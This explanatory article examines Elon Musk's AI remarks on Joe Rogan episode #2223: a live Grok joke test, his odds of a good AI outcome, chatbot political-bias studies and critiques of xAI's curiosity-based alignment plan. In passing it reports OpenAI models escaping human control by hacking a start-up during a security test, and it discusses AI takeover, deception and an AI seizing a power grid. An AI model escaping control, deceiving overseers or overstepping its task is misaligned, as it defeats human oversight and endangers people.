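# Elon Musk on The Joe Rogan Experience #2223 (November 2024): AI risk, Grok and the election

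## The episode and where AI comes up in it

In episode #2223 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, Joe Rogan, an American comedian and martial-arts commentator with one of the largest podcast audiences in the world, talks at length with Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owns the social network X (formerly Twitter). Rogan released the episode on Monday 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election, and most of it is about that election. Musk was campaigning for Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, against Vice President Kamala Harris. Artificial intelligence takes up about 13 minutes, split between a live test of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and a short exchange much later about robots, jobs and the odds of a good outcome. People still cite the episode for Musk's views on AI risk, and sometimes attribute to it things he said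 elsewhere.

### Release and endorsement

The two men talked in Rogan's studio in Austin, Texas (The Spectator Australia, 2024). They must have recorded the episode on the day it came out, because near the end Musk speaks of "the election tomorrow". Rogan also mentions a text message Musk sent him on the way to the studio, about a legal fight in Pennsylvania over Musk's petition to swing-state voters.

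A fair estimate of the episode's length is two and three-quarter hours, though reports range from two and a half hours to more than three. The fullest transcript, Speak's *#2223*, ends after two hours and 41 minutes, including nearly three minutes of advertisements. A copy on YouTube lasts two hours and 45 minutes.

Press coverage focused on what Rogan wrote when he posted the episode on X. He called Musk's argument "the most compelling case for Trump you'll hear" and added that this was an endorsement. CNN (2024) reported that Trump's team promptly presented it as a major win. Musk had endorsed Trump in July, according to The Daily Beast (2024). Rogan had interviewed Trump in October, and a planned interview with Harris had fallen through the week before, as TheWrap (2024) noted. On the show, Rogan says her campaign wanted him to travel to her and offered 45 minutes. The large audience numbers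 mentioned in the conversation (some 70 million views on X, by Rogan's count) are for the Trump interview, not this episode.

The episode was Musk's fifth visit to the show. On his first, in September 2018, he smoked marijuana on camera and also discussed AI, as shown by Fortune's headline, *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018). He returned in May 2020, February 2021 and autumn 2023. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2223 (2024)*, a fan-style digest of his interviews, wrongly counts the 2024 episode as his third.

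### Musk and AI up to November 2024

By then Musk had been warning about AI in public for ten years. In 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. An existential threat usually means a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, which began as a non-profit laboratory and later made ChatGPT. He left its board in 2018. By 2024 he was suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its founding purpose for profit.

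In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asking laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. He registered xAI as a company that same month, announced it publicly in July and released Grok in November. By the time he appeared on Rogan's show in November 2024, he was well known for warning about AI and also owned a company competing to build it. His car company, Tesla, was developing self-driving cars and a humanoid robot. He was also one of Trump's largest donors, having given well over $100 million to America PAC, the campaign group he set up in 2024.

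Grok runs inside X, and in November 2024 it was mainly a feature for paying subscribers. Nobody on the show names a version, but the current one was Grok-2, which xAI had released in August.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text by training on a great deal of it. During training, the developers have the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a passage, and they adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right continuation more likely. In a further round, people or other models rate its answers, and more training shifts it towards the kind that score well. The company then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user types anything. A chatbot's manner on a touchy subject can therefore come from the original text, the ratings or the instructions, and the user sees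 only the result. This matters for the Grok test, in which two users try to guess from a handful of jokes what sort of machine they are using.

### The order of the conversation

The times below follow Speak's transcript, advertisements included, and are approximate.

| Time | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:13 | Video games, sleep, diet, meat and the climate |
| 0:13–0:41 | Musk's purchase of Twitter, censorship, a federal lawsuit against SpaceX, the First Amendment |
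| 0:41–1:00 | Covid, drug companies, legal and illegal drugs, the software maker John McAfee |
| 1:00–1:07 | Peanut, a pet squirrel that the authorities in New York State had killed |
| 1:07–1:34 | Trump, immigration and the swing states, Harris, abuse in the entertainment industry |
| 1:34–1:41 | Tesla's cars, phones, video on X |
| **1:41–1:49** | **Grok** |
| 1:49–2:11 | Transgender athletes, free speech, the press, Hollywood |
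| 2:11–2:30 | Federal agencies, regulation, debt, tariffs, manufacturing |
| **2:30–2:35** | **Automation, robots, the odds of a good outcome** |
| 2:35–2:39 | Satellite internet, the next hundred years |
| 2:39–2:41 | A last appeal to vote |

The two AI passages take up about eight per cent of the running time, including a minute in the first about the businessman Mark Cuban's glasses. Rogan starts both. At 1:41 he asks how Musk is integrating Grok with X and what his plans for artificial intelligence are. Musk explains where to find the button in the app, says that Grok allows humour, and suggests trying it out. He doesn't answer the question about his plans. The two then try to get Grok to tell rude jokes, and the results disappoint them both.

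The second passage opens with Rogan asking what people will do for income and a sense of purpose once machines take over manufacturing and driving. Musk says the problem is 15 or 20 years away, wonders how people will find meaning when a computer can do everything better, and puts the chance of a good outcome at 80%, "maybe 90".

Forty minutes of other conversation separate the discussion of Grok from the discussion of AI's long-term stakes, and neither man connects them. With Grok on the screen, they talk about comedy and political bias. When they discuss the long-term stakes, they are picturing robots and don't mention Grok. The episode doesn't include Musk's view of how a chatbot's character bears on the fate of humanity.

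AI also comes up in passing. Musk lists autonomy and humanoid robots among Tesla's projects at 1:39, and at 2:12 he mentions having asked "the AI" how many federal agencies there are (around 450, it seems, depending on what counts as one). At 2:37 Rogan asks for the chances that "we" ruin the whole thing and suggests 50%. He is asking about civilisation over the next century, not about AI, and Musk answers by discussing nuclear war and the decline of Rome and Egypt.

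### How far to trust the transcripts

The transcript from Speak, which sells transcription software, is unedited machine output. It covers the whole conversation but garbles words. It often has "ai" where a speaker said "I", "like" or "time", so a search for "AI" returns many false hits.

The worst transcription error is in the first half-minute. Musk talks about a world ranking dominated by China, with some from Korea and Taiwan, and Rogan appears to ask whether Musk is in the top 20 "in Ai". A second transcript shows that the ranking is for the video game *Diablo*. Speak's automatic summary of the episode nonetheless opens with China's technological and economic dominance and the rise of Asian countries. It also lists AI as a theme, based on website building and recruitment, which come from the advertisements, and leaves out Grok.

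The second transcript is of a YouTube re-upload titled *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* (2024). It reads much better and names the speakers, whom Speak labels only "Speaker 0" and "Speaker 1". But it jumps from minute 6 to minute 38 and ends shortly after two hours, so the exchange on robots is missing. Its timestamps are also three minutes behind Speak's at first and more than four minutes ahead later.

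Its speaker labels are also often wrong. In the passage on John McAfee, it attributes to Musk the remark that "we" had McAfee on the podcast while he was on the run, which can only be Rogan speaking. It also attributes to Rogan a memory of sitting two tables from Trump at a White House dinner that Musk had attended. Speak names the right speaker in both places. It too makes mistakes when the speakers interrupt each other, and it sometimes assigns half a sentence to the wrong person, but on the whole its labels fit what is being said far better.

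During the Grok test, someone remarks that Grok is much like ChatGPT without the "woke parameters", and later that it is "going woke". Both lines are attributed to Musk in the re-upload's transcript but to Rogan in Speak's. Given the two records, Rogan more likely said both, and the first sounds like a host summing up what his guest has just told him. Musk seems to share the sentiment, since he doesn't object to either remark and goes straight on to mock Google's chatbot, Gemini.

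Musk Wiki takes its quotations from a third version, a manual transcription by the website Singju Post. This helps check the most important figure in the episode, because Musk Wiki's paraphrase, that a good outcome is roughly 80% and perhaps 90% likely, matches Speak's text. The two sources differ on who said a sentence about taking away people's ability to discern what is true. Musk Wiki presents it as part of Musk's thinking on "truth-seeking", but Speak's transcript attributes it to Rogan, who is talking about the prohibition of drugs.

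### Themes from other appearances

Accounts of this episode include ideas from elsewhere, the clearest case being Musk's view that an AI built to find out what is true would be safer. He said this on Fox News in April 2023 and again when he launched xAI. With Rogan, he talks at length about truth in connection with the press, censorship and Community Notes, the feature that lets X users attach corrections to posts, but he never applies the idea to AI.

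He also doesn't discuss regulating AI, though he complains for a quarter of an hour about regulation that holds up rocket launches and high-speed rail. In 2018, he had told Rogan about his failed attempts to get AI regulated. Neither OpenAI nor the 2023 letter comes up. His often-quoted estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" is from a talk to the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh. The press reported the talk on 30 October, five days before the episode.

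The re-upload's title is false. Nobody in the conversation mentions Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, although the video's description refers to human trials and people merging with AI. The closest the conversation comes to discussing an apocalypse is a joke about preferring Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, to James Cameron, who made *The Terminator*.

Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan and Elon Musk start off JRE episode having a laugh* describes a different Grok demonstration, from Musk's return in 2025, when he and Rogan opened the show with Grok's flirtatious "sexy mode". In the November 2024 episode, after Grok's first tame joke, Musk said they needed to release an "unhinged mode".

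## The chance that AI turns out well or badly

Rogan asks what could make up for lost income and purpose among factory workers and Teamsters (members of the main American truck drivers' union). People keep proposing a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but Rogan thinks it would solve only part of the problem.

Musk first says that some issues belong to the next one to three years and others to the next five or ten, but that this one is "15, 20 years" away. He then restates Rogan's worry about how people will find meaning in life if computers and robots can do everything better than they can. He doesn't answer, and in Speak's transcript he immediately says that AI is "80% likely to be a good outcome, like, maybe 90". Sportskeeda quotes the same two figures.

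The rest of the exchange is about robots. Musk thinks everyone will have a personal one, like C-3PO or R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, and that in 20 years there will be more humanoid robots than people. Rogan pictures a rich man walking through New York between two Tesla robots, and restaurants making the robots wait outside. Rogan never asks about the 10% or 20% chance of a bad outcome. Musk doesn't say what period his odds cover, define a good outcome or explain how he got the number. A few minutes later, when Rogan asks about the next century, Musk doubts that a hundred-year estimate means anything.

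The "15, 20 years" is odd too. In Riyadh the week before, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and would match all humans combined about three years after that (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI*). Perhaps with Rogan he was thinking of physical work, since the question was about factories and trucks. But if AI could do any desk job by 2026, many people would face the question of meaning well before 2039.

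### What a good outcome would look like

Musk described the good outcome in more detail when he returned to Rogan's show in October 2025. In Speak's transcript of that episode, *#2404*, he calls it "sustainable abundance," in which everyone has the goods, services and medical care they want and the rainforest is still standing. Rogan says this sounds like the ideal socialist utopia. Musk again raises the question of meaning and hopes people will find it outside work. Rogan points to the independently wealthy, who mostly spend their time on things they enjoy. But they are a small group in a society that still runs on other people's work, so their example is weak evidence about a world in which nobody's work is needed.

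Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, pushed him harder on income in July 2026. According to *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026), Musk told her that money won't matter in 2036 and that people may still work as a hobby, as some now grow their own tomatoes. He thinks the Treasury should send people cheques until then. When she objected that this would cause inflation, he replied that robots would produce so much that prices would fall anyway. He is right if output grows faster than the money supply, which may well happen once the robots have arrived, but may not in the years before, when people have begun to lose their jobs and robots aren't yet producing that much.

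In September 2026, a reporter for China's state broadcaster asked Elon Musk how to keep a few technology companies from monopolising resources. In *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (陈, 2026), Musk replies that there will be more than enough robots to meet every human need, so nobody will hoard them, and anyone who wants a castle can have robots build one. An abundance of cheap robots would help, but it wouldn't settle the question of ownership, because someone would still own the land under the castle.

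Musk told an audience in Riyadh that humanoid robots would outnumber people by 2040. Days later, he told Rogan it would take 20 years, which would be 2044. By September 2026 he was predicting at least a billion robots within ten years, ten billion in 15 and perhaps 100 billion in 20.

Current production is tiny by comparison. The market research firms Omdia and IDC put worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in 2025 at roughly 13,000 and 18,000. If the true figure was 15,000 and no robot ever wears out, shipments would have to almost double every year for 19 years for robots to outnumber a little over nine billion people by 2044. To meet the newer forecast of a billion robots by 2036, shipments would have to grow about 2.6-fold every year for 11 years. Factories would then make about 600 million robots in the last year, more than six times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now.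 Doubling shipments every year would give only about 60 million robots by 2036.

Shipments did grow much faster than that in 2025, but young industries often do for a few years when they start from almost nothing. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Tesla's own robot, Optimus, still needed human operators in October 2024. Musk calls himself "pathologically optimistic", and his dates for Tesla's cars have often slipped. He nevertheless told *The Economist*, in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, that people don't realise that what he says "will come to pass". The forecast that robots will outnumber people by 2044 isn't impossible, but it requires growth that hardly any manufactured product has sustained for two decades at that scale.

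### "Not good", "bad" and "annihilation"

In Riyadh, Musk said that AI would most likely be great, but that there "could be" a 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad". Back on Rogan's show in February 2025, he spoke of "only 20 percent chance of annihilation", a line that Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* takes from a published transcript. These two figures and the 80% to 90% are estimates for three different events, though people tend to treat them as the same estimate, and 80 and 20 do add up to 100.

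"Not good" is the broadest of the three terms. It covers extinction, a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone, and a comfortable world in which people have nothing to do. "Bad" is narrower because it leaves out outcomes that are merely disappointing. "Annihilation" is narrower still because it is only one kind of bad outcome. The chance of annihilation therefore can't exceed the chance of a bad outcome, which can't exceed the chance of one that isn't good.

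Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a good outcome, 12% to a world in which people survive without purpose or freedom, and 8% to extinction. This forecast is consistent with what Musk told Rogan in November 2024. It also matches the upper end of the Riyadh estimate if the purposeless world counts as bad, but falls just below the lower end if only extinction does. It contradicts Musk's February 2025 statement, in which he put the chance of annihilation at 20%.

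The November and February figures are compatible only if the chance of a good outcome is no higher than 80% and every other outcome is annihilation, so "maybe 90" is too high. Musk did say in February that the outcome would be "either super awesome or super bad", with nothing in the middle. But in the same conversation he worried about an all-powerful AI "nanny" with rigid political views, which he called a miserable outcome. People would presumably survive that outcome, so part of the remaining 20% would have to go to it rather than to annihilation.

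The definition of a good outcome could matter more than whether the chance of a bad one is 10% or 20%. Musk told *The Economist* that humans will no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. That loss of control, if permanent, counts as an existential catastrophe, so anyone who expects it and still calls the future bright is defining a good outcome differently. Musk recommends Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent machines run a society of contented humans, as a guide. If he counts that as success, his 80% or 90% chance of a good outcome includes worlds that many researchers would count as failures.

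### Whether the figure moved

Musk was using these numbers before he went on Rogan's show. In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference in California, he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. He adopted Hinton's estimate, which may be the closest he came to deriving the numbers.

The only timeframe for Musk's estimate comes from Senator Ted Cruz, who recalled on television in September 2026 that Musk had told him AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) adds that Musk spoke of the next "5 to 10 years" on Cruz's podcast. TMZ dates that podcast to January, but it may be the interview Cruz released in March 2025.

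| Date | Occasion | Event | Chance | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | AI ends humanity | about 10% or 20% | none |
| October 2024 | Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | 10% to 20% | none |
| November 2024 | Rogan #2223 | good outcome | 80%, "maybe 90" | none |
| February 2025 | Rogan #2281 | annihilation | 20% | none |
| March 2025 or January 2026 | Cruz's podcast | AI wipes out humanity | 10% to 20% | 5 to 10 years |
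| September 2026 | Chinese state television | good outlook | 90% | none |

In the September 2026 interview, Musk gave a 10% risk alongside the 90%. The published Chinese text describes it as a risk of "being replaced", which might mean losing jobs, losing control or dying out. That wording may be partly the translator's. Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), a Russian summary, describes it only as a negative scenario.

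Musk's estimate of the risk has hardly moved, and the latest figure is at the optimistic end of the range he gave Rogan. Over the same period AI advanced so fast that Musk, in the Chinese interview, described seeing one breakthrough before going to sleep, another on waking and a third by lunch. The day after he recorded his interview with *The Economist*, OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Two months later Musk put the risk at 10%.

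Musk probably uses "10% to 20%" to mean that the danger is serious and the odds are favourable, and he has probably never recalculated it. The forecast has no deadline, so it needn't change just because the technology arrives sooner. But two years of evidence on how well companies control their systems should have changed it, unless the good and bad news cancelled out.

Musk's attitude to the risk has changed more than his estimate of it. In 2024 he told the Riyadh audience that AI was a significant existential threat that deserved close attention. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). When Minton Beddoes asked a year later whether he had changed his mind about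 killer robots, he said the risk was still not zero but that he had decided to look on the bright side.

### Other people's estimates

AI researchers' estimates of the risk depend heavily on the question they are asked. In late 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the largest survey of its kind up to then. They asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. Another question asked for the chance that humans' failure to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, with no time limit. The median answer to that was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

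The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. Musk's 20% is close to the mean answer to the second question but twice the median answer, and he was talking about annihilation alone. The researchers answered before the advances of the following three years, so their figures are a better comparison for Musk's views in 2024 than for his views in 2026.

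The newer estimate closest to Musk's comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Life.ru reports that he sees the main threat in a future superintelligence that improves itself, rather than in present systems.

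One person's estimate of the chance that AI turns out badly can vary widely depending on what counts as failure. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years at 46%.

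### Building what one fears

Musk put the chance of catastrophe at up to one in five in the same weeks that xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. Someone can hold that estimate and still have a reason to build AI if they believe that it is coming whatever they do, that it will probably turn out well, and that a more careful builder would improve the odds.

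Musk's firmest belief is that AI is coming anyway. He told *The Economist* that all roads seem to lead to faster AI, and that one can be sad about it "or join the club". This is plausible for a single company, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have carried on if xAI had never existed. It's weaker for the industry as a whole, because each company can cite the others as its reason to continue, and together they produce the race that each calls inevitable. Musk still acts as if something can be done. In the same interview he proposed that the leading labs hold a call about safety every few weeks, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026). That September he backed a call for a slowdown.

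An 80% chance that AI turns out well doesn't settle whether to build it now or later. Musk said that even if a stop button existed, we probably shouldn't press it, since the most likely result is abundance for all. This compares AI with no AI at all, but companies and governments more often choose between AI now and AI somewhat later. If five more years of safety work cut the risk from 20% to 15%, someone who accepts Musk's odds could want the abundance and still prefer to wait for it. Waiting would also do harm, because people would die of diseases that AI might have cured.

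Another argument is that a safer builder improves the odds. The usual objection is that one more competitor makes everyone hurry. In an invented example, the risk is 20% if xAI stays out. If it joins, it has a one in ten chance of building the system that matters, and its system would carry a risk of only 10%. Joining then lowers the overall risk to 19%. But if the extra competition raises the risk from everyone else's systems to 22%, the overall risk rises to 20.8%. With these numbers, joining does more harm than good if it pushes the others' risk above about 21%.

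Musk's answer, which he gave to an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator in June 2025, is that he would rather take part than watch. A spectator does have little influence, but the remark doesn't address how his taking part affects the others. Neither does his wish to be alive to see what happens, which is a motive for being there whatever the odds.

The case for joining also depends on xAI being near the front and safer than its rivals. In September 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.7 was not as good as Anthropic's latest model and that he expected to catch up with the leaders some time in 2027. A company that trails can still hire good people and lobby governments, but it is less likely to build the decisive system, and its spending adds to the pressure on the rest. Musk has also tried to start a safer AI company before. He told Rogan in February 2025 that he had wanted to create the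 opposite of Google, which he thought wasn't paying enough attention to the dangers. The result was OpenAI, which he later sued. With xAI he is relying on a different safeguard, an AI built to seek the truth.

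## "Woke AI", Grok and truth-seeking as a safety measure

Rogan and Musk spent about seven minutes on Grok, xAI's attempt at such an AI. Rogan asked what it was based on, and Musk said that xAI had trained it on everything available in digital form, including the internet and books. One of them, probably Rogan, concluded that it was much like ChatGPT without the "woke parameters". Musk said he wanted a future where comedy is legal and suggested that Grok roast something. Rogan picked transgender women who compete in women's swimming.

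### The roast

Grok first answered with a string of swimming puns about the public debate and said nothing about the swimmers themselves. Musk told them to ask again for something far more vulgar, with forbidden words. In its second answer, Grok called itself a gentlemanly AI and joked about people's reactions. A third request, for still more vulgarity, produced a crude word for male anatomy, but the joke mocked people who object to the swimmers. Rogan then remarked that Grok was "going woke". EssentiallySports also attributes the line to him, and describes Musk conceding, almost inaudibly, that it needed a little work.

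Rogan then put the conclusion into the request by asking for a roast of the "preposterousness" of biological men pretending to be women and competing against them. This time Grok mocked the athletes, comparing them to a cook who enters the wrong dish in a contest, but Rogan thought Grok was "dancing around it". On the last attempt, they told Grok not to hold back. It teased the critics again, then joked about identifying as an aeroplane. Musk said some of it was not bad.

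Between the last two attempts, Musk explained that Grok is supposed to fulfill any legal request. By that standard it did fairly well. It held back on the swearing at first but never refused a request outright. The two men were bothered because the jokes were weak and took the wrong side.

Five answers in one conversation are weak evidence, and a request to roast a topic doesn't specify whom to mock. Grok mocked the critics by default, and mocked the athletes when Rogan explicitly asked it to. But people had been complaining about the same default for a year. Know Your Meme describes an X user who said the newly released Grok might need "some tweaking" because it had answered yes when asked whether trans women are real women. According to The Mary Sue, Musk responded to such complaints by saying he was working to make Grok "politically neutral".

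In December 2023 Musk blamed Grok's training text, writing that the internet was overrun with "woke nonsense". When users noticed Grok citing OpenAI's policies, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had picked some up by accident. A model trained on much the same text as its rivals will tend to lean the same way, and after a year of work the lean still showed in the jokes Rogan read out. In the studio Musk could only type requests like any other user, but his engineers could change the system prompt or train the model further, which they did in 2025.

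### What Gemini was asked

Musk gave Google's Gemini as his example of a really bad chatbot. He told Rogan that people had asked it which was worse, global thermonuclear war or misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic champion, and that its answer was misgendering.

In February 2024, users had actually asked Gemini whether it would be acceptable to misgender Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. In the version Pinkvilla quotes in *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner*, Gemini first says no, then calls the question complex and goes through considerations on different sides. Musk's paraphrase captures why people found the answer absurd, but nobody had asked Gemini to rank misgendering against nuclear war. Someone can believe an act is always wrong and still consider nuclear war far worse. Musk also told Rogan, correctly, that Jenner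 herself had disagreed with Gemini. According to Market Realist, she said she would be fine with being misgendered if it prevented a nuclear apocalypse.

He left out that Grok had failed the same test. Robert Graham, a fact-checker, asked Grok the question and got an even firmer answer than Gemini's. Grok ruled out misgendering anyone for any reason, as Thalen reported in *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI's 'woke' refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner*. Other users got more nuanced answers that were still against misgendering. Grok could draw on posts on X, where Gemini's answer was circulating, so it may have copied some of the wording.

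Google was already in trouble over Gemini's image generator, which had sometimes declined to depict white people and had drawn Vikings, popes and Nazis as people of colour. Google suspended it, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were unacceptable and promised structural changes, according to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024). The company said less about Gemini's text answers, and the Office of Senator Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, complained in a letter that Google had made no public statement acknowledging them. Google seems to have corrected at least one. Musk had shared an answer in which Gemini wouldn't say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and MPR News, in *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024), found that the chatbot now answered that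 Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths.

Pinkvilla quotes Musk as writing, in response to the Gemini episode, that the only approach to AI safety that would work, in his opinion, "is to be maximally truth-seeking". He didn't repeat this conclusion when he told Rogan the Gemini story nine months later.

### Lean, refusal and danger

Musk complains that companies create "woke AI" by training or instructing their systems to favour progressive social views over truth. The phrase has since appeared in a federal order. People use it to describe a political lean in a chatbot's answers, a chatbot's refusal to do what a user asks, and a dangerous goal in a powerful AI system.

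Political bias, refusals and dangerous behavior can each occur without the others. Grok went along with the requests, but its jokes leaned left. A chatbot could decline every political question without leaning either way. An AI with centrist opinions could still seize a power grid if that helped it finish a task.

The Jenner answer is evidence of a political lean, but it would be evidence of danger only if the rule behind it carried over from words to actions in a system with the power to act. Musk thinks it could, and has elsewhere imagined an AI that treats misgendering as the worst possible wrong and gets rid of humans so that nobody can commit it. Researchers do worry about systems that follow a rule to an absurd extreme, but almost any rule would be dangerous if taken to that extreme, including one to protect free speech.

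### How far chatbots lean

Most tests find that chatbots lean left. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, and found every model it tested to be economically left and socially libertarian. It suggests that the models share politically slanted training text. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the lean to alignment instead, arguing that the aims companies train into their models, such as avoiding harm, are closer to progressive values. To avoid this lean, xAI needs different text if the training text is the main cause, but changing how responses are rated during alignment might be enough if alignment is.

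By 2026 Grok seems to have moved away from the others. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, took eight chatbots through 20 role-played situations, such as a union drive at work, each in four stages with growing pressure to take a side. Versions of three of these chatbots, Grok, GPT and Claude, also acted as judges and scored the answers on ten traits, half of them liberal and half conservative. On the combined scale, from −100 for the far right to +100 for the far left, seven chatbots averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much from one situation to the next that the result isn't statistically different from zero. (One sentence in the paper gives −22.7 for Grok, without explanation.)

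The zero point is doubtful too. When the researchers showed the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored about 15. Measured from there, Grok would be 23 points to the right of centre, and the other seven between 9 and 23 points to the left. This rough correction would make Grok about as partisan as the most left-leaning model in the test.

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk offered it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he calls "Wokepedia". A larger study, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The researchers then checked the ratings against experts' scores for the politicians'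 parties.

The judges found bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia and 29.7% of their ratings of Wikipedia. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right and more negative about social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured. Every judge found more bias in Grokipedia, though Grok found the smallest difference. The percentages mean little, since Claude rated only a quarter of the articles neutral, while the Chinese model DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. The judges used a definition of neutrality inspired by Wikipedia's policy, but when the researchers removed it and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, 86% stayed exactly the same.

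Vlahos and colleagues call the earlier evidence on Grok's own politics mixed. Some evaluations found that it leaned left, like most models, while another found that it was the only right-leaning model of the eight tested. Grok's versions and instructions change often, so each evaluation may have been accurate when it was done.

### The case for a truth-seeking AI

Musk set out his alternative when he launched xAI in July 2023. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, and that a "maximally curious" AI was the best idea he had for making it safe. His argument needs three premises:

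1. A company can build an AI whose ruling aim is to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI will find a universe with humans in it more interesting than one without them, much as Earth is more interesting than Mars.
3. It will therefore keep humans around, in a condition that we would be happy with.

Musk argued only for the second. He preferred this plan to programming morality into a machine, because that raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught to be good could become the opposite, which people in the field call the Waluigi effect, after the evil double of a Nintendo character.

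His other argument is about lying, and his favourite illustration is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is ordered to take its crew to an alien monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, so it kills them. An AI trained to say things its makers know to be false may learn that deception is acceptable, and people can't correct a system whose reports they can't trust. This is the better of the two arguments, but it supports an AI that tells the truth, while the plan for xAI was an AI that seeks it. An AI could seek the truth and still lie to people, as a spy does.

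By November 2025, Musk was saying on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast that an AI should care about truth, beauty and curiosity. Perhaps he had come to think that curiosity wasn't enough. But beauty, like morality, raises the problem of whose idea of it the AI should have.

### Would curiosity protect anyone?

Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten within days of the launch, points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It could also scan everyone, run simulations and dispose of the originals, or learn what it wanted to know and move on. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025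 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that happy, healthy and free humans aren't an efficient means of producing truths.

Musk could reply that a curious mind has good reason not to destroy what it can't rebuild. Biologists want rainforests left standing partly because nobody knows everything that is in them, and a simulation may leave out whatever its maker hasn't yet discovered. An AI with a whole solar system to study would also lose little by leaving the Earth alone. This gives the AI a reason to keep some humans, which it could do in a good zoo, but not to keep eight billion of them or let them run their own affairs.

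Knowing what is true is also different from wanting what is good, since a doctor and a poisoner can know the same pharmacology. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people mostly value truth because it helps them get something else. Knowledge might still change values. One reader of Astral Codex Ten conjectured that people who became their ideal, fully informed selves would mostly converge on the same ethics, though another doubted it. Even if the conjecture is true, humans start out with sympathy for each other and a machine might not. A language model is a better candidate for this convergence than most machines because it learns from human writing, and Alexander thinks such models are surprisingly well suited to learning moral principles.

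His other main objection is to the first premise. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims produce the same behaviour. Suppose xAI rewards an AI for acting curious, and it explores jungles and the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to want complete knowledge of the solar system, which it could most surely get by emptying the solar system. Alexander says the problem is no worse for xAI than for anyone else, but he thinks parts of xAI's plan would make it harder to solve in practice. Companies can fix problems in an obedient AI while it does office work, and he doubts that a curious one would be much use there. Someone can also tell an obedient AI to stop. Musk could order an obedient AI to try being curious and call off the experiment if it went badly.

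If an AI is obedient, whoever gives it orders could become a dictator, which Musk was trying to avoid. Alexander sympathises, and finds it creepy to build one group's morality into a machine. But he replies that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, and couldn't undo that choice.

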